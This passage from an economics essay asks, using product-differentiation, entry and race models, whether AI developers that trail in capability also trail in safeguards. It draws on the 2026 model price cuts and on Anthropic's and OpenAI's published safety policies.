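| One taste, some buy nothing | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| One taste, everyone buys | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Separate tastes, everyone buys | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The close laggard drops safety in every row. The distant laggard's choice varies by row. In the second row it also drops safety, like the laggard in the earlier example of a language model whose basic abilities everyone values.

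This reverses when buyers' taste for safety is separate from their taste for capability. With only one taste, the people who buy the less capable model also care least about safety, so they hardly miss it. With separate tastes, many of them care a lot about safety and would switch to the leader if the laggard dropped it. The distant laggard's share of buyers would then fall from a third to a quarter, and its price would fall slightly, even though the leader would charge more.

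If buyers have separate tastes for capability and safety, a less capable developer might want to be the safer one. If the leader had no safeguards, the distant laggard would earn 0.044 with none and 0.084 with full safety. If buyers had only one taste covering both qualities and everyone bought, adding safety would make the two products more alike and cut the laggard's profit to 0.011.

I suspect real buyers fall somewhere between these cases. A bank probably wants more of both qualities than a student does, but a school may care more about safety and a programmer more about capability.

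### Which quality separates the firms

In the example, the laggard could not change its capability. If firms can choose both qualities, they must also choose which one to differ in. Lauga and Ofek (2011), in *Product Positioning in a Two-Dimensional Vertical Differentiation Model*, find that firms always differ in the quality with the wider range when higher quality is not too costly to supply. If capability can vary more than safety, measured by what buyers will pay for, the firms would then differ in capability.

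In Lauga and Ofek's model, the level of safety depends on how much better quality adds to the cost of each unit. If it adds little, both firms choose the highest level of the quality they share. If it adds a moderate amount, both choose the lowest. If it adds a lot, the firms differ in both qualities, with one firm choosing the highest level of each and the other choosing the lowest.

So a developer that trails in capability would also trail in safety only when quality is expensive to supply. In the moderate case, both developers would have weak safeguards, and comparing them would show no gap. The 2026 version of Anthropic's filters added only about 1% to computing costs, which suggests that the first case applies to safeguards of that kind. But this again assumes that buyers will pay for them.

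The same pattern appears when buyers disagree about what is better. In *Competition in multi-characteristics spaces*, Irmen and Thisse (1997) study products with any number of characteristics, where each buyer has an ideal version and dislikes products far from it. If one characteristic matters sufficiently more to buyers than the rest, the firms choose opposite extremes of that characteristic and make their products identical in all the others. The difference in that one characteristic is enough to prevent a price war.

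In *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996) work out how much more a characteristic has to matter. In their model, buyers' ideal products are spread evenly over a square, with one characteristic on each axis. A buyer's dislike of a product grows with the square of its distance from the ideal in each characteristic, multiplied by a weight that is the same for every buyer. Production costs nothing, and everyone buys.

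If the first weight is more than 2.46 times the second, the firms differ only in the first characteristic. If it is less than 0.406 times the second, they differ only in the second characteristic. Between those two ratios, either outcome is an equilibrium. When the firms differ in the first characteristic, each charges a price equal to the first weight, so both earn more by differing in whichever characteristic buyers care about more.

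When products can differ in only one characteristic, a firm has to choose between differing from its rival, which keeps prices up, and staying in the middle of the market, where it can reach the most buyers. A second characteristic lets it do both, by moving away from its rival in one and staying in the middle in the other. Ansari and colleagues give the example of chocolate ice cream, in which fat ranged from zero to about 22 grams per 100-gram serving while nearly every brand had around 25 grams of sugar.

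If strictness is a matter of taste, refusals may work like the sugar. If something else separates the developers more strongly, this result suggests that they would all settle on a moderate level of strictness, too strict for some customers and too lax for others. If buyers care most about strictness, one developer would be very strict and the other very permissive, but the model does not imply that the permissive one would be less capable.

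Ansari and colleagues also warn that looking at only some characteristics can lead to the wrong conclusion. Someone who compared only developers' safeguards might find no difference and conclude that the developers compete fiercely on price, even though their capabilities are far apart.

### When one quality changes the cost of the other

These results rely on evenly spread tastes and simple costs. Barigozzi and Ma drop most of those assumptions. They allow any number of qualities and a wide range of distributions of taste, and the unit cost can rise with quality in almost any way as long as each improvement costs more than the last. They still assume that there are two firms, that development costs nothing, that consumers' tastes for different qualities are unrelated, and that everyone buys.

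Suppose the firms differ in capability and tastes for capability are evenly spread. Barigozzi and Ma prove that one more unit of any other quality, such as safety, must then cost both firms the same. If the cost of safety does not depend on capability, this can happen only when the firm that trails in capability offers the same level of safety as the leader.

If the cost of safety does depend on capability, the firms' safety will differ. In one of their examples, tastes for each quality run from 1 to 2 and a product with qualities x and y has a unit cost of

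x²/2 + kxy + y²/2

Improving one quality makes the other more expensive to improve if k is positive, and cheaper if k is negative. In the table, x is capability and y is safety, but these labels are not Barigozzi and Ma's.

| k | Laggard's capability | Leader's capability | Laggard's safety | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| −1/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

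When k is 1/4, the less capable firm is the safer one, because it can supply safety at a lower cost. When k is −1/2, the leader is ahead in both capability and safety. Garella and Lambertini reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *Bidimensional quality competition and scope economies* (2008). One firm leads in both qualities if producing them together saves money, and each firm leads in one if it costs more.

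It is not obvious which row fits AI. A filter that adds 1% to the computation costs more per query on a large model than on a small one, which would make k slightly positive. But a more capable model may be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. It would then need less checking to reach the same level of safety, which would make k negative.

The level of safety the firms choose depends on the average buyer's taste for it. When k is zero, both firms choose a safety of 1.5, equal to the average taste. If more buyers have a strong taste for safety, so that the average rises to 1.67, both firms raise their safety to 1.67. Stronger customer demand for safety would then improve the laggard's safeguards as much as the leader's.

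Firms probably won't match exactly, though. Barigozzi and Ma think that most firms will differ a little in every quality, because tastes are rarely spread evenly and costs are rarely independent. They mention BMW, known for performance, and Lexus, known for comfort, both of which are better than a Yugo in both respects. Their equations also describe what an equilibrium must look like if one exists, but don't prove that one does. They checked by computer whether one exists in a single case, where both firms have a safety of 1.67.

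Garella and Lambertini (2014), in *Bidimensional Vertical Differentiation*, find that a minimum standard for one quality also affects the other. A law on safeguards might therefore change how capable a model the trailing developer chooses to sell, and a study of safeguards alone would miss that effect.

### Safeguards that make a model less useful

A model with strong safeguards may refuse harmless requests or answer more slowly. In the original example, with a single taste, suppose full safeguards are worth 0.3 to buyers as protection but reduce usefulness by 0.1, for a net benefit of 0.2. The leader's overall quality is then 0.9. The close laggard still earns more without safeguards (0.017 against 0.005), and the distant one still earns more with them (0.019 against 0.015).

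If the loss of usefulness is 0.4, buyers would rather have no safeguards. The leader's overall quality is then only 0.6, and the close laggard can overtake it by dropping its own safeguards, which raises the laggard's quality to 0.65 and its profit from 0.005 to 0.021. But the leader can also drop its safeguards, which raises its quality to 0.7 and puts it ahead again.

The close laggard now has a quality of 0.65, nearly level with the leader, and earns 0.005. If it put its safeguards back, its quality would fall to 0.55 but it would earn 0.011. The lower-quality product would then have more safeguards. I don't take this as a forecast, since a developer that wants a worse product has easier ways to get one, such as selling a smaller model. More importantly, the leader no longer has a commercial reason to keep its safeguards.

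The size of the loss therefore matters. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which most customers would hardly notice. A customer whose work involves viruses or software exploits might have a much larger share of requests blocked.

### Safety that counts only above a threshold

Buyers may not value every small improvement in safety. A company might check only whether a model passes its security review. Suppose safety in the original example is worth 0.3 if it reaches the required level and nothing otherwise. The laggard then gains nothing from partial safeguards, so it has to choose between meeting the required level and having no safeguards.

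The laggard chooses no safety if its capability is above about 0.41, or 59% of the leader's. A laggard at 0.45 now chooses none, though it would have chosen some if buyers had valued each improvement. The two original laggards behave as before.

If buyers instead refuse to use any model that falls short of the threshold, however capable it is, no laggard can sell a model without safeguards. With full safety, the close laggard would earn 0.005 from its best model but 0.021 from a model with a capability of only 0.27. It would therefore still choose a low-quality position, but by holding back capability.

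If only some buyers insist on the threshold, a laggard might sell only to the others. The leader would then be the only supplier for the buyers who insist on it, which gives it a reason to keep its price high. That would help a laggard with weak safeguards until the leader decided that winning the other buyers was worth a price cut.

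## Entering second, and how the leader responds

In the models so far, both firms choose their qualities at the same time. A trailing AI developer usually knows which product it will compete with, because the leader's is already on sale. The leader can prepare for a rival in advance or respond after it enters.

### Blockaded, deterred and accommodated entry

Economists call the firm already in the market the incumbent and the newcomer the entrant. An incumbent blockades entry if it can behave as though it had no potential rival and the entrant would still lose money. It deters entry if it keeps the entrant out by changing its own product or price. It accommodates entry if it lets the entrant in and chooses its own product with that in mind.

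*Vertical Product Differentiation, Entry-Deterrence Strategies, and Entry Qualities* (Noh and Moschini, 2005) works out when each happens. The incumbent chooses its quality first. The entrant sees that choice, decides whether to pay a fixed entry cost, and picks its own quality if it enters. Then both firms set prices. The model assumes that higher quality raises unit cost and that every consumer buys once both firms are in the market.

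Their cost formula is the one behind the earlier example with 1,000 buyers, θ spread evenly from 16 to 24, and a unit cost of s². In that market, an entrant facing an incumbent of quality s_I does best with

(s_I + 32)/3 if it enters above

(s_I + 8)/3 if it enters below

Before subtracting the entry cost, the entrant earns about $55.60 times the cube of the gap between its quality and the incumbent's. It therefore enters on whichever side of the incumbent allows a larger gap. It offers higher quality if the incumbent's quality is below 10 and lower quality if it is above 10. Quality 10 is what the average buyer would choose if every product sold at cost.

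| Entry cost | Outcome | Incumbent's quality | Entrant's quality | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,430 or more | Blockaded | 8 | – | $64,000 |
| $5,000 | Deterred | 9.3 | – | $62,800 |
| Less than $3,560 | Accommodated | 10 | 6 or 14 | $14,200 |

An incumbent that faces no threat of entry chooses quality 8, which suits its least interested buyers, and charges the most they will pay. An entrant could then offer a much higher quality, 13.3, and earn about $8,430 before paying to enter, so it would stay out only if entry cost at least that much.

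If entry costs $5,000, the incumbent raises its quality to about 9.3, just enough to make entry from above unprofitable. This reduces its profit by less than 2%, while letting the entrant in would reduce it by more than three quarters. Even if entry costs just above $3,560 and deterrence requires a quality of nearly 10, the incumbent gives up only about $2,750 in profit.

If entry costs less than $3,560, the incumbent can't keep the entrant out with any choice of quality, because there is always enough room above or below it. The incumbent chooses a middle quality and serves two thirds of the buyers. The entrant can sell quality 6 for $47 or quality 14 for $207, and either way it serves the other third and earns $3,560 before the entry cost. When the two firms chose at the same time, they picked 7 and 13 and earned $12,000 each. The first firm therefore gains by moving early, while the second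 earns far less, partly because its rival is now four units of quality away instead of six.

The entry cost needed to blockade entry also depends on the spread of tastes. If θ ran from about 10 to 18, $5,700 would be enough, because a lone incumbent would give up its least interested buyers and choose a quality nearer the middle, leaving the entrant less room. The $3,560 boundary would not change.

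Buyers do not necessarily gain when an incumbent improves its product to keep a rival out. In the example with an entry cost of $5,000, the price rises from $128 to $154 and 80 people stop buying. The total gain to buyers falls slightly, from $32,000 to $31,400. If the rival entered, it would rise to $80,400. But Noh and Moschini also find that entry can waste money. In this example, a second product leaves buyers and firms better off overall only if entry costs less than $1,000, but a rival will enter at a cost of up to $3,560.

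### When the second firm ends up below

In that market, the entrant could equally well sell a better or a worse product. This changes when θ starts at zero and some people buy nothing. Moorthy (1988) concluded that the first firm can defend itself by taking the most attractive position before anyone else. With the same cost formula and θ from 0 to 1, two firms choosing at the same time pick qualities of 0.41 and 0.20. If one firm chooses first, its best choice is about 0.31, just high enough to make the second firm prefer a lower quality. The first firm then earns more than twice as much as the second.

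Hung and Schmitt (1988, 1992) studied development costs that don't depend on output, rather than unit costs. According to Noh and Moschini's summary, the threat of entry leads the first firm to offer lower quality than is technically possible, and the quality gap between two established firms narrows.

The invented market with 2,400 buyers and free quality shows why the threat of a third firm might narrow the quality gap. Suppose a third firm can enter for $4,000. With the leader at 7 and the laggard at 4, it would enter at about 5.5 and take in $4,400, leaving the laggard with $400. If the laggard had chosen 4.3 instead, the third firm could take in slightly less than $4,000 and would stay out. The laggard would then earn $8,330, only about $70 less than it would earn at 4 if no third firm could enter.

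Donnenfeld and Weber (1995) also looked at two established firms facing a newcomer. If the two choose their qualities independently, they deter entry too often. If they collude, they are more likely to let the newcomer in. If entry costs are high enough to keep the newcomer out on their own, the two firms again make their qualities as different as possible. Noh and Moschini's incumbent could protect itself only by raising its quality, so whether a threat of entry raises or lowers quality depends on the costs and on which firms are already in the market.

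In AI, the leader's response depends largely on how much it costs to enter. Training a model from scratch is expensive, but a company that starts from another developer's open-weight model pays much less. When entry is cheap, the leader cannot deter rivals and can only choose how to compete with them.

### Staying small to avoid a fight

An entrant may be able to match the leader's quality without starting a price war if it stays small. In *Judo Economics*, Gelman and Salop (1983) describe an entrant that limits its capacity and offers a low price. The incumbent can win back the entrant's customers only by lowering its price to everyone, so it may prefer to let them go.

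In the invented market, a leader with quality 7 and no rival charges $84 and earns $100,800. Suppose a newcomer also has quality 7 but can serve only 703 customers, and offers them a price of $24.60. If the leader undercuts it, about 2,050 people buy and the leader earns $50,400. If the leader instead charges $59.40 to the people the newcomer cannot serve, it sells 849 units and again earns $50,400. It has no reason to fight. (This assumes that the keenest buyers get the newcomer's product.)

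The newcomer earns $17,300, about twice what the laggard earned with quality 4 and no limit on its size. A second firm can therefore stay small instead of offering lower quality. If the newcomer had any more capacity or charged any higher price, the leader would earn more by undercutting it.

The strategy works only if the newcomer cannot grow. A developer that can rent more servers next month is not committed to staying small, so the leader has reason to worry. A developer that releases open weights has even less control over how many customers its model reaches, since any host with spare servers can offer it.

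Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) put such behaviour into a broader scheme in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. A firm plays the puppy dog when it invests less than it otherwise would to look harmless. This strategy is profitable if the investment would make the firm a more aggressive competitor and its rival would respond to aggression by cutting prices. A laggard deciding whether to improve its product is in that position, because the leader cuts its price when the two products become more alike. It stays inferior for the same reason that Gelman and Salop's entrant stays small, which is to avoid provoking a price cut.

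### The leader's own cheap version

So far the leader has sold one product, but it could answer a cheap rival by also selling a cheap version. In the invented market this would be a mistake. The table shows what happens if the leader keeps its product of quality 7 and adds a second product, while the laggard stays at quality 4. Quality is free, and the firms compete on price.

| Leader's second product | Leader's total profit | Laggard's profit |
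|---|---|---|
| None | $58,800 | $8,400 |
| Quality 2 | $54,800 | $6,300 |
| Quality 4 | $43,200 | $0 |
| Quality 5 | $51,300 | $4,500 |

At quality 5, the leader sells 300 units of its cheap version for $15 each, but the laggard halves its price to $6. To keep its own customers from switching, the leader has to cut the price of its better product from $42 to $39. The leader would have been better off not selling the cheap version.

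Champsaur and Rochet (1989) reached a similar conclusion in *Multiproduct Duopolists*, where each firm can offer a range of qualities. A wide range lets a firm charge different buyers different prices, but products close in quality to the rival's make price competition harsher. Near the rival's range, the second effect outweighs the first, so the firms leave a gap between their ranges.

If the leader puts a cheap version of quality 4 on sale first, the laggard may still enter. *Credible Spatial Preemption* (Judd, 1985) explains why. Once the laggard has entered with the same quality, the leader earns $43,200 if it keeps its cheap version and $58,800 if it withdraws it. A laggard that expects the withdrawal will enter anyway. If the leader released its cheap version as an open-weight model, it could not withdraw it, so its threat to keep the product on the market would be believable. But the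 leader would then compete with its own free product and earn $43,200 even if nobody entered, less than it earns by accommodating the laggard.

When a lower-quality rival enters, some incumbents launch a cheap product of their own, called a "fighting brand", while others drop the cheap products they already have. *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (Johnson and Myatt, 2003) tries to explain the difference. In its model, firms choose quantities, and the incumbent's response depends on how marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit, changes with sales. If marginal revenue falls steadily as sales grow, the incumbent tends to pull back from the low end. If it rises over some range, as it can when buyers fall into separate groups, the incumbent may expand at the low end instead.

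Separate groups of customers can change the answer. Suppose 100 businesses would each pay up to $100 for the full version of some software and up to $60 for a basic version, while 100 students would each pay up to $20 for either. Supplying either version costs nothing.

- Alone, the leader sells only the full version, for $100, and earns $10,000. If it also sold the cheap one for $20, businesses would gain $40 by buying it, so the leader could charge them no more than $60 for the full version. It would earn $8,000 in all.
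- Now a rival offers 50 cheap copies at $20. To keep all the businesses, the leader has to cut the full version to $60 anyway, which brings in $6,000. If it held out at $100, it would keep only half of them and earn $5,000.
- Since the full version's price has already fallen, a cheap version no longer does any damage. The leader can sell one to the 50 students the rival cannot serve and earn another $1,000.

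The rival's limited supply is essential, because if the rival could serve everyone, the leader's cheap version would only start a price war at the bottom of the market.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a range of models, and both cut their prices sharply in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives a timeline. The prices below are per million tokens (pieces of words), first for text that a customer sends to the model and then for text that the model writes.

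| Date | Model | Earlier or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's cheapest) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic's mid-range model) | $3 / $15 planned | Stays at $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (the top GPT-5.6 model) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 for three months |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
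| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

Over these three months, the price of text written by OpenAI's cheapest model fell by 92%. Woolf puts the August cut in Sol's price at about 20%, which is right for the text customers send, but the price of the text Sol writes fell by a third.

The companies did not attribute these changes to their rivals. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July cuts to greater efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the low-level code that runs on OpenAI's chips, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and had designed experiments that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports a similar explanation for the September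 changes. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5. It gave no reason for making Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent and cancelling the rise planned for 1 September, which it announced in a note added to *Claude Sonnet 5* on 10 August.

Efficiency is probably part of the explanation, but the two gains that OpenAI quantified would together lower costs by about 30%, far short of the 80% cut to Luna's price. The pattern of the July cuts also points to competition. OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range Terra by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, so the largest cut came where cheap rivals were strongest. Woolf notes that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

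Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also reports that Chinese open-weight models were making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. It says OpenAI cut GPT-5.6's prices three weeks after launch, although price cuts often come months after a launch. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, compares Sonnet 5's price of $10 per million output tokens with the $4.40 Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2. The planned rise to $15 would have made Sonnet 5 more than three times as expensive as GLM-5.2.

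The two US companies were also competing with each other. Woolf sees the cuts partly as tit-for-tat, and the two companies released their cheaper September models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune the price war was reducing the two companies' ability to profit from AI. With two leaders and several cheap rivals, nobody can say how much of any one price cut was a response to the trailing firms.

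Neither company withdrew from the low end, so the cuts look more like Johnson and Myatt's fighting brands than the retreat expected when tastes are evenly spread. Companies using AI for difficult programming and companies using it to sort documents may be separate enough groups to explain this. Limited computing capacity may also have contributed, since a rival short of servers cannot take every low-end customer.

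The earlier economic models include the assumption that a leader lowers its prices when a trailing firm's product gets closer to its own, and the events of 2026 are consistent with that. But the pressure that Woolf, Axios and Liu describe came from the cheaper AI models' capabilities and prices. A rival that had only strengthened its safeguards would probably not have provoked the same response, so the price cuts give a trailing developer little reason to fear matching the leader on safety.

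The leaders' cheaper models do not all have weaker safeguards either. Sonnet 5 blocks a narrower range of hacking tasks than Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5, which Anthropic attributes to Sonnet 5's lower risk. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 never produced a complete working exploit for Firefox. The far more capable Opus 5.5 costs less than the model it replaced, but Nolan notes that it launched with the level of safeguards Anthropic had previously reserved for the Fable models. Anthropic seems to have matched its safeguards to each model's capabilities rather than its price.

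### Does a low position last?

The models treat quality as fixed once chosen, but products improve, and a laggard might overtake the leader, which economists call leapfrogging. Suppose research makes quality 10 possible in the invented market, where the leader has quality 7 and the laggard has 4.

| | Old leader's profit | Old laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves | $58,800 | $8,400 |
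| Only the leader moves to 10 | $106,700 | $10,700 |
| Only the laggard moves to 10 | $11,100 | $63,500 |

If the two are racing for an improvement that only one can have, the leader has more at stake. Winning rather than losing is worth $95,600 to the leader and $52,800 to the laggard. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) made this argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, where a firm with market power will outbid a newcomer for a new technology because competition between them would reduce their combined profit.

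A leader that feels safe has less reason to improve. It gains only $47,900 by raising its quality from 7 to 10, compared with neither firm improving, because it already earns a good profit at 7. The laggard gains $55,100. If the improvement costs $50,000, the leader won't make it, but the laggard will, and will overtake the leader.

Much therefore depends on how quickly the leader notices what its rival is doing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) shows that even a small lead can make the other firm give up if the leader can always see a challenge coming in time to respond. The race stays close if the trailing firm can get ahead before the leader reacts.

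Other economists have modelled second firms that wait on purpose. In *Better Late than Early* (1995), Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe an equilibrium in which one firm launches a low-quality product early while the other keeps developing, launches a better one later and earns more. In *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (2001), Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube find that the later firm earns more when research is expensive, but that when it is cheap, the firms race to be first and end up earning the same. In both papers the second firm sells the better product, so entering late does not necessarily mean choosing lower quality.

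Historical evidence also suggests that early positions are fragile. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) studied 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The early leaders that did well had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. However, the categories were mostly consumer goods, and the study focuses more on order of entry than on product quality.

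In AI, positions can change within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good, for a fifth of the price. A laggard that had set its quality far enough below Astra's to avoid close competition would have faced a close competitor at a much lower price less than four weeks later. In such a market, a firm that wants to stay at low quality has to choose that position again with every release, and each release is also a chance to move up.

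### Are safeguards a commitment?

A low-quality position softens price competition only if the leader believes the laggard will stay there. Suppose safeguards are the quality buyers pay for, they cost nothing, and the laggard can add them in a day. The leader sells quality 7 for $42 and the laggard sells quality 4 for $12. The laggard could add full safeguards, charge just under $42 and sell to 1,800 people. It would earn about $75,600 instead of $8,400, at least until the leader responded. A leader that expected this would not charge $42. If both firms can change their quality as easily as their prices, they end up with identical products and a price war.

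Filters come close to this case. Safeguards trained into a model take longer to change, but a new model comes out every month or two, so even these are less permanent than a factory.

A developer cannot recall released weights, so releasing a model with weak safeguards is a lasting commitment to them, at least for that model. A developer cannot commit to strong safeguards in the same way, because users can remove them from released weights.

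An open-weight developer is therefore better able than a closed one to stay at a low level of safety. Releasing weights has this effect whatever the developer's motive. The developer may want outside programmers to build on its models, or may lack the servers to run them for everyone.

A leader has the opposite difficulty of giving buyers and rivals a reason to believe it will keep its strong safeguards, which consist partly of filters it could weaken at any time. A published safety policy could provide that reason if the developer is willing to be bound by it.

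### What leading developers say about less careful rivals

In its first policy of this kind, from 2023, Anthropic made a nearly binding promise to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

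The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates two levels of protection. The first is what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, this includes filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The second is a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these on its own, but it promises to try to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

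Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

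Part of each company's safety effort therefore depends on its rivals. Anthropic would do more if others did, and OpenAI might do less if others did less, though still more than they do. The leader in the unit-cost model likewise lowers its quality when the laggard does, but by a smaller amount.

In the economic models, a leader benefits from an inferior rival because the gap in quality lets it charge more. Anthropic instead treats careless rivals as a threat, which makes sense if safeguards slow a developer down more than they attract customers. It would have less reason to fear falling behind them if it expected buyers to pay enough for better safeguards.

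Developers can also change these policies fairly easily, which makes them weaker commitments. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it calls the targets in its accompanying roadmap public goals, not hard commitments. Some of the changes may have been improvements. But a trailing developer deciding how far to fall behind on safety cannot treat the leader's current safety level as fixed, and under OpenAI's clause, the trailing developer's own decision could lead the leader to lower that level.

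## Economic models of AI developers choosing safety

Anthropic's worry about careless rivals fits models of a race, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward, better than models of price competition. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have modelled AI developers directly, some as racers and others as sellers. None of the models below has a trailing developer that weakens its safeguards to avoid a price war. In some, it has other reasons to be less safe, and in one, the firm that comes second is the safer of the two.

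### Races with a single prize

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. Only the winner gets a prize. A disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer, including those that lost the race.

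Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people). When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

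Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth $100 billion and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the firms' combined speed. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the chance that it does equals the percentage of its resources it put into speed.

| Number of firms | Share each puts into speed | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
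|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | $20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | $0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −$14 billion |

With five firms, all would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that dropped out alone would expect to lose about $27 billion, because the other four would keep racing and a disaster would hit it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that because a catastrophe would affect these firms anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

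The table assumes equal firms. Now suppose there are two, and the laggard gets less speed than the leader from the same resources.

| Laggard's speed per dollar, relative to the leader's | Leader's share for speed | Laggard's share for speed | Laggard's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 17% | 22% | 39% | 19% |
| A tenth | 10% | 25% | 19% | 13% |

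The laggard now chooses to be less safe than the leader. The leader will probably win anyway, so extra speed raises its chances by only a small proportion, while the laggard has more to gain from the same effort. The race still becomes safer overall as the gap widens, because the leader can slow down and still probably win. Jensen and colleagues find something similar when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. In that case, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to reduce safety, whereas a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win easily and spend heavily on safety.

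A firm may also gain by committing to put less into speed. If one of two equal firms could bind itself to put only 10% into speed, the other would do best with about 15%. The chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 13%. The committed firm would expect $22 billion instead of $20 billion, and its rival would expect $38 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment to caution can slow the other firms down and leave everyone better off. A promise the firm could quietly break would not work, because the firm would want to speed up again once its rival had slowed down.

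According to UChicago News, extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster. The model therefore does not imply that depriving developers of resources always helps.

### How a race differs from a market

In the hypothetical market, the trailing firm sold to people who would not pay for the leader's product. A race to AGI has no such customers. The second firm to reach AGI earns nothing, however cheap its system is, so it cannot profit by selling a lower-quality one.

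In the classical models, a laggard that nearly matches the leader's quality provokes price cuts and earns less, so it chooses low quality to stay behind. A race has no price competition, and every step closer to the leader improves the laggard's chances of winning, so it neglects safety to catch up.

AI developers seem to be in both situations. They sell many models that are well behind the best, so the winner isn't the only one that earns anything. But they may also expect AGI to be worth far more than their present sales. A developer should behave more like a seller if it depends on this year's customers, and more like a racer if its investors are paying for a chance at AGI. The same developer might even keep strong safeguards on its current products while spending too little on making its next system safe.

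### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

In other markets, both firms keep selling but the first to release has a lasting advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it is unsafe. Testing catches only some unsafe systems. If one firm releases first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

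Suppose a firm selling alone earns $100 million per period from a safe system and loses $500 million if the system is unsafe. When both firms sell, they split these amounts. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The firms use similar methods, so the risks are correlated, and the chance that both systems are safe is 72%. Assume that testing catches every problem. A firm that releases alone in the first period loses $20 million on average in that period, so the firms' combined profit is highest if both wait. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

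| Share the first firm keeps | Release, rival waits | Wait, rival waits | Release, rival releases | Wait, rival releases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $31 | $44 | $34 | $37 | Both wait |
| 70% | $38 | $44 | $34 | $30 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | $46 | $44 | $34 | $22 | Both release |

When a first mover keeps 80%, each firm releases too early and ends up $10 million worse off than if both had waited. At 70%, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". They find that early release becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the two technologies become more alike. An early lead is worth most if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would not compete anyway.

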